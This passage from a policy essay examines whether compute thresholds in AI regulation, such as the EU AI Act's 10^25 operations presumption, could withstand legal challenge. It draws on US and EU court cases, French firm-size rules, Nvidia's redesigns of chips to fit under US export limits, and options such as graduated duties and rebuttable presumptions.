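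Two telephone cases show how much explanation is enough. In the D.C. Circuit's *National Association of State Utility Consumer Advocates v. Federal Communications Commission* (2004), consumer advocates challenged an increase in the maximum monthly line charge from $5.00 to $6.50. The Commission had justified the increase by finding that a "substantial" number of lines cost more than $5.00 to provide. The advocates' own study found 33 million such lines, or 30 per cent of all residential and small business lines, but the advocates replied that the other 70 per cent cost less. The judges upheld the increase because the Commission had weighed efficient pricing against affordable service and had explained the balance. They would overturn a cut-off only if it was "patently unreasonable, having no relationship to the underlying regulatory problem".

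The other case concerned the fee that payphone owners receive for calls made without coins. The D.C. Circuit (2000) approved the fee on the third attempt, after twice sending it back because the Commission had not justified it properly. This time the Commission had calculated that a typical payphone cost $101.29 a month, excluding the coin mechanism, and spread that cost over the calls made from a phone that just covered its costs. This gave a fee of 24 cents, and anyone who disagreed with it could point to the step they thought was wrong.

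An agency's evidence doesn't have to be complete. In *FCC v. Prometheus Radio Project* (2021), the Supreme Court upheld the FCC's decision to relax limits on owning television stations, even though the data on its effects were incomplete. The law firm Severson summarises the test as whether an agency acted within a "zone of reasonableness" and reasonably explained its decision.

An American agency that adopted 10^26 operations without giving any reason, as Biden's order did, would therefore struggle to defend the threshold. The threshold would be much easier to defend if the agency explained which models it wanted to cover, why compute was the best available measure and why it had rounded the number, even if it could not show that danger begins there.

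### What European judges would ask

*Arcelor* is closer to the AI Act because it concerned a new and complicated European scheme. From 2005, the EU required steelworks to hold allowances for their carbon emissions, but left out the aluminium and plastics industries, which partly compete with steel. Steelmakers argued that this was unequal treatment.

The judges agreed that the industries were comparable because all of them emitted greenhouse gases, regardless of how much each emitted. By the same reasoning, a developer could argue that its model is comparable to one trained with much less compute if both could contribute to the risks that the AI Act addresses. The case would then depend on whether treating the two models differently was justified.

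The European Court of Justice put the burden of justification on the legislature, which had to show that it had used objective criteria suited to its aim and based on the scientific information available at the time. The legislature met this burden with figures on emissions and on the number of plants:

| Industry | Emissions in 1990 (million tonnes of CO2) | Covered at first? |
|---|---|---|
| Steel | 174.8 | yes |
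| Chemicals, including plastics | 26.2 | no |
| Non-ferrous metals, including aluminium | 16.2 | no |

The chemical industry also had about 34,000 installations, and adding them to a scheme that covered about 10,000 could have overwhelmed it. The steelmakers suggested covering only the largest chemical plants, since 96 of them produced nearly 59 per cent of the industry's emissions. The judges replied that these figures were for industrial sites, each of which might contain several installations, so they did not prove the steelmakers' point. They also said the legislature was free to start with whole industries rather than set a threshold for each one.

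The judgment is not fully convincing. The steelmakers had pointed out that the scheme covered paper mills, which emitted 10.6 million tonnes, less than the excluded metals. The judges compared the metals only with steel and didn't answer the point about paper mills.

The EU's compute threshold would probably survive a similar challenge. The Commission could cite the novelty of the rules, the link between compute and capability, and the wish to cover GPT-4 and similar models. It could also cite its limited capacity to examine models, because the judges accepted administrative workload as a legitimate reason. The weakest part of its defence would be that it had done little technical study before the negotiators chose the number.

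The judgment also required a legislature that introduces a scheme step by step to review it "at reasonable intervals". The AI Act calls its number an initial threshold, so the longer the Commission leaves it unchanged without explaining why, the less it can defend the number as only a first step.

### What people do near a line

A sharp line gives people a reason to stay just below it. Many French labour laws, such as those requiring a works council and profit sharing, apply only to firms with at least 50 employees. Using data from 1995 to 2007, Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen found unusually many French firms just below 50 employees and unusually few just above (*Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, 2016). They estimated that the laws cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3 per cent tax on labour. With French wages slow to adjust, they put the total loss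 at about 3.4 per cent of GDP, compared with 1.3 per cent if wages had been fully flexible.

Some of these firms may have stayed below 50 employees only on paper. Philippe Askenazy, Thomas Breda and colleagues later compared different official records and found signs that firms under-reported their workforce to do so. This matters for AI because regulators mostly rely on developers to declare their own compute.

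The limits on chip exports are a closer example. In October 2022, the United States began to require a licence for selling advanced AI chips to China. The limit used a performance score, which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each number it processes. The Nvidia A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is

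312 × 16 = 4,992

The limit on computing performance was 4,800, just low enough to include Nvidia's A100. But a chip needed a licence only if it also exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia reduced the A100's data speed to 400, kept its computing performance, and sold the result in China as the A800. It later sold a similar version of its faster H100 as the H800. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, the basis of DeepSeek-R1, on 2,048 H800s.

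The government changed the limits several times:

| Date | Change | Effect on Nvidia's chips |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Drops the test of data exchange, and adds lower limits that start at 2,400 for many chips | Stops the A800 and H800. Nvidia designs the H20, which scores 2,368 |
| April 2025 | Requires a licence for the H20 and for chips that match its memory or data exchange speeds | Stops the H20, until the government agrees in the summer to grant licences |
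| January 2026 | Allows case-by-case approval for chips that score below 21,000 and have memory speeds below 6,500 gigabytes per second | Makes the H200, which scores about 15,800, eligible |

Nvidia's H20 chip scored only 1.3 per cent below the limit. Nvidia had reduced the performance that the 2023 limits measured, but it gave the chip faster memory than the H100's, which made it well suited to running finished models. The limits did not count memory speed until the government added it to the criteria in 2025.

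These changes also create uncertainty for the industry. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, warned in December 2023 that if a company redesigned a chip around the limit, she would restrict the new chip the next day. This approach may discourage companies from designing to the limit, but a company can also obey the published rule and still lose its market.

Developers could stay below a training threshold quite cheaply. A company that planned to use 1.5 × 10^25 operations could cut the run by a third and avoid the EU's presumption. If better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability threefold a year, it would make up the difference in

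ln 1.5 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 0.37 years

or a little over four months. Outsiders would struggle to detect such a pattern. Epoch AI's estimates from test scores are wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is enough to hide a cluster of models just below 10^25.

### Softening the cut-off

Lawmakers can reduce the unfairness of a sharp line and the incentive to stay below it, but most ways of doing so make the law less predictable.

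A regulator can publish its reasons for a threshold without making the rule less certain. It can state why it chose the measure, which range the evidence supports, that it picked a round number within that range for convenience, and what evidence would lead it to change the threshold. This doesn't help the developer at 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP, but it lets critics challenge a bad range, which matters more for safety.

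Graduated duties cost little certainty, because developers can still look up what applies to them. Brandeis described how several states had handled the mortgage tax:

| State | Tax per $100 | Largest jump |
|---|---|---|
| Kentucky | nothing below five years, 20 cents from five years | 20 cents |
| Minnesota | 15 cents up to five years, 25 cents beyond | 10 cents |
| South Dakota | 10 cents for each year or part of a year, up to 50 cents | 10 cents |
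| Oklahoma | 2 cents below two years, rising in steps to 10 cents from five years | 2 cents |

Oklahoma had four cut-offs and Kentucky had one, but a borrower on the wrong side of a cut-off in Oklahoma lost only a tenth as much. Pistillo and colleagues describe similar proposals for AI. The Center for AI Policy's draft Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 would place lighter duties, such as registration, on developers of medium-concern models, which start at 10^24 operations. Developers of high-concern models, which start at 10^26, would need a safety plan and a permit.

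Some duties could increase gradually with the amount of compute used. If developers had to spend 1 per cent of the cost of training on safety tests, a developer using 9.9 × 10^24 operations would spend about $69,300 and one using 1.01 × 10^25 would spend about $70,700. Other duties can't increase gradually, because a developer either has permission to train a model or doesn't. Sharp lines are therefore hardest to avoid for bans and permits, which are also the rules where they affect developers most.

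An expiry date forces legislators to reconsider a threshold, but nobody can be sure what will replace it. If they don't agree in time, the duties lapse and dangerous models may go unexamined. A safer version would keep the old threshold in force until a new one replaces it, and require the regulator to justify any delay publicly. Lawmakers could also publish a schedule of future thresholds so that developers can plan, but if the forecast behind it is wrong, the law will contain the wrong thresholds.

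Combining criteria can make a law fit its purpose better, but each criterion adds another sharp cut-off, such as the revenue condition in California's SB 53. If a law applies only when every criterion is met, a company can avoid the law by falling below any one of them, as Nvidia did in 2022 when it slowed the exchange of data between chips. If meeting any one criterion is enough, avoidance is harder but false alarms are more common. A weighted score avoids both problems, but its weights are arbitrary and it may be hard to calculate before training.

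France has softened its 50-employee threshold in a different way. Since 2020, many of the duties tied to it have applied only after a firm has had at least 50 employees for five years in a row. A similar delay would not work for an AI model, because its training compute never falls and it may be obsolete within five years, but it could work for a threshold based on a company's revenue or spending.

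A rebuttable presumption, like the EU's, reduces certainty the most, because a developer above the line may not know whether it will win an exemption until the Commission decides. It also returns judgement to officials, as Schauer's argument implies. If nearly every developer could win an exemption, the threshold would do little to determine which developers the rules cover.

The EU's threshold is harder to avoid because the Commission can also designate models below 10^25 operations, so a developer that stops at 9.9 × 10^24 might still be designated. This power works best if the Commission uses it rarely and for reasons it has published in advance, such as unusually strong results on capability tests. Developers of ordinary models just below the line could then rely on the threshold, but the Commission could still designate a leading model trained with slightly less compute.
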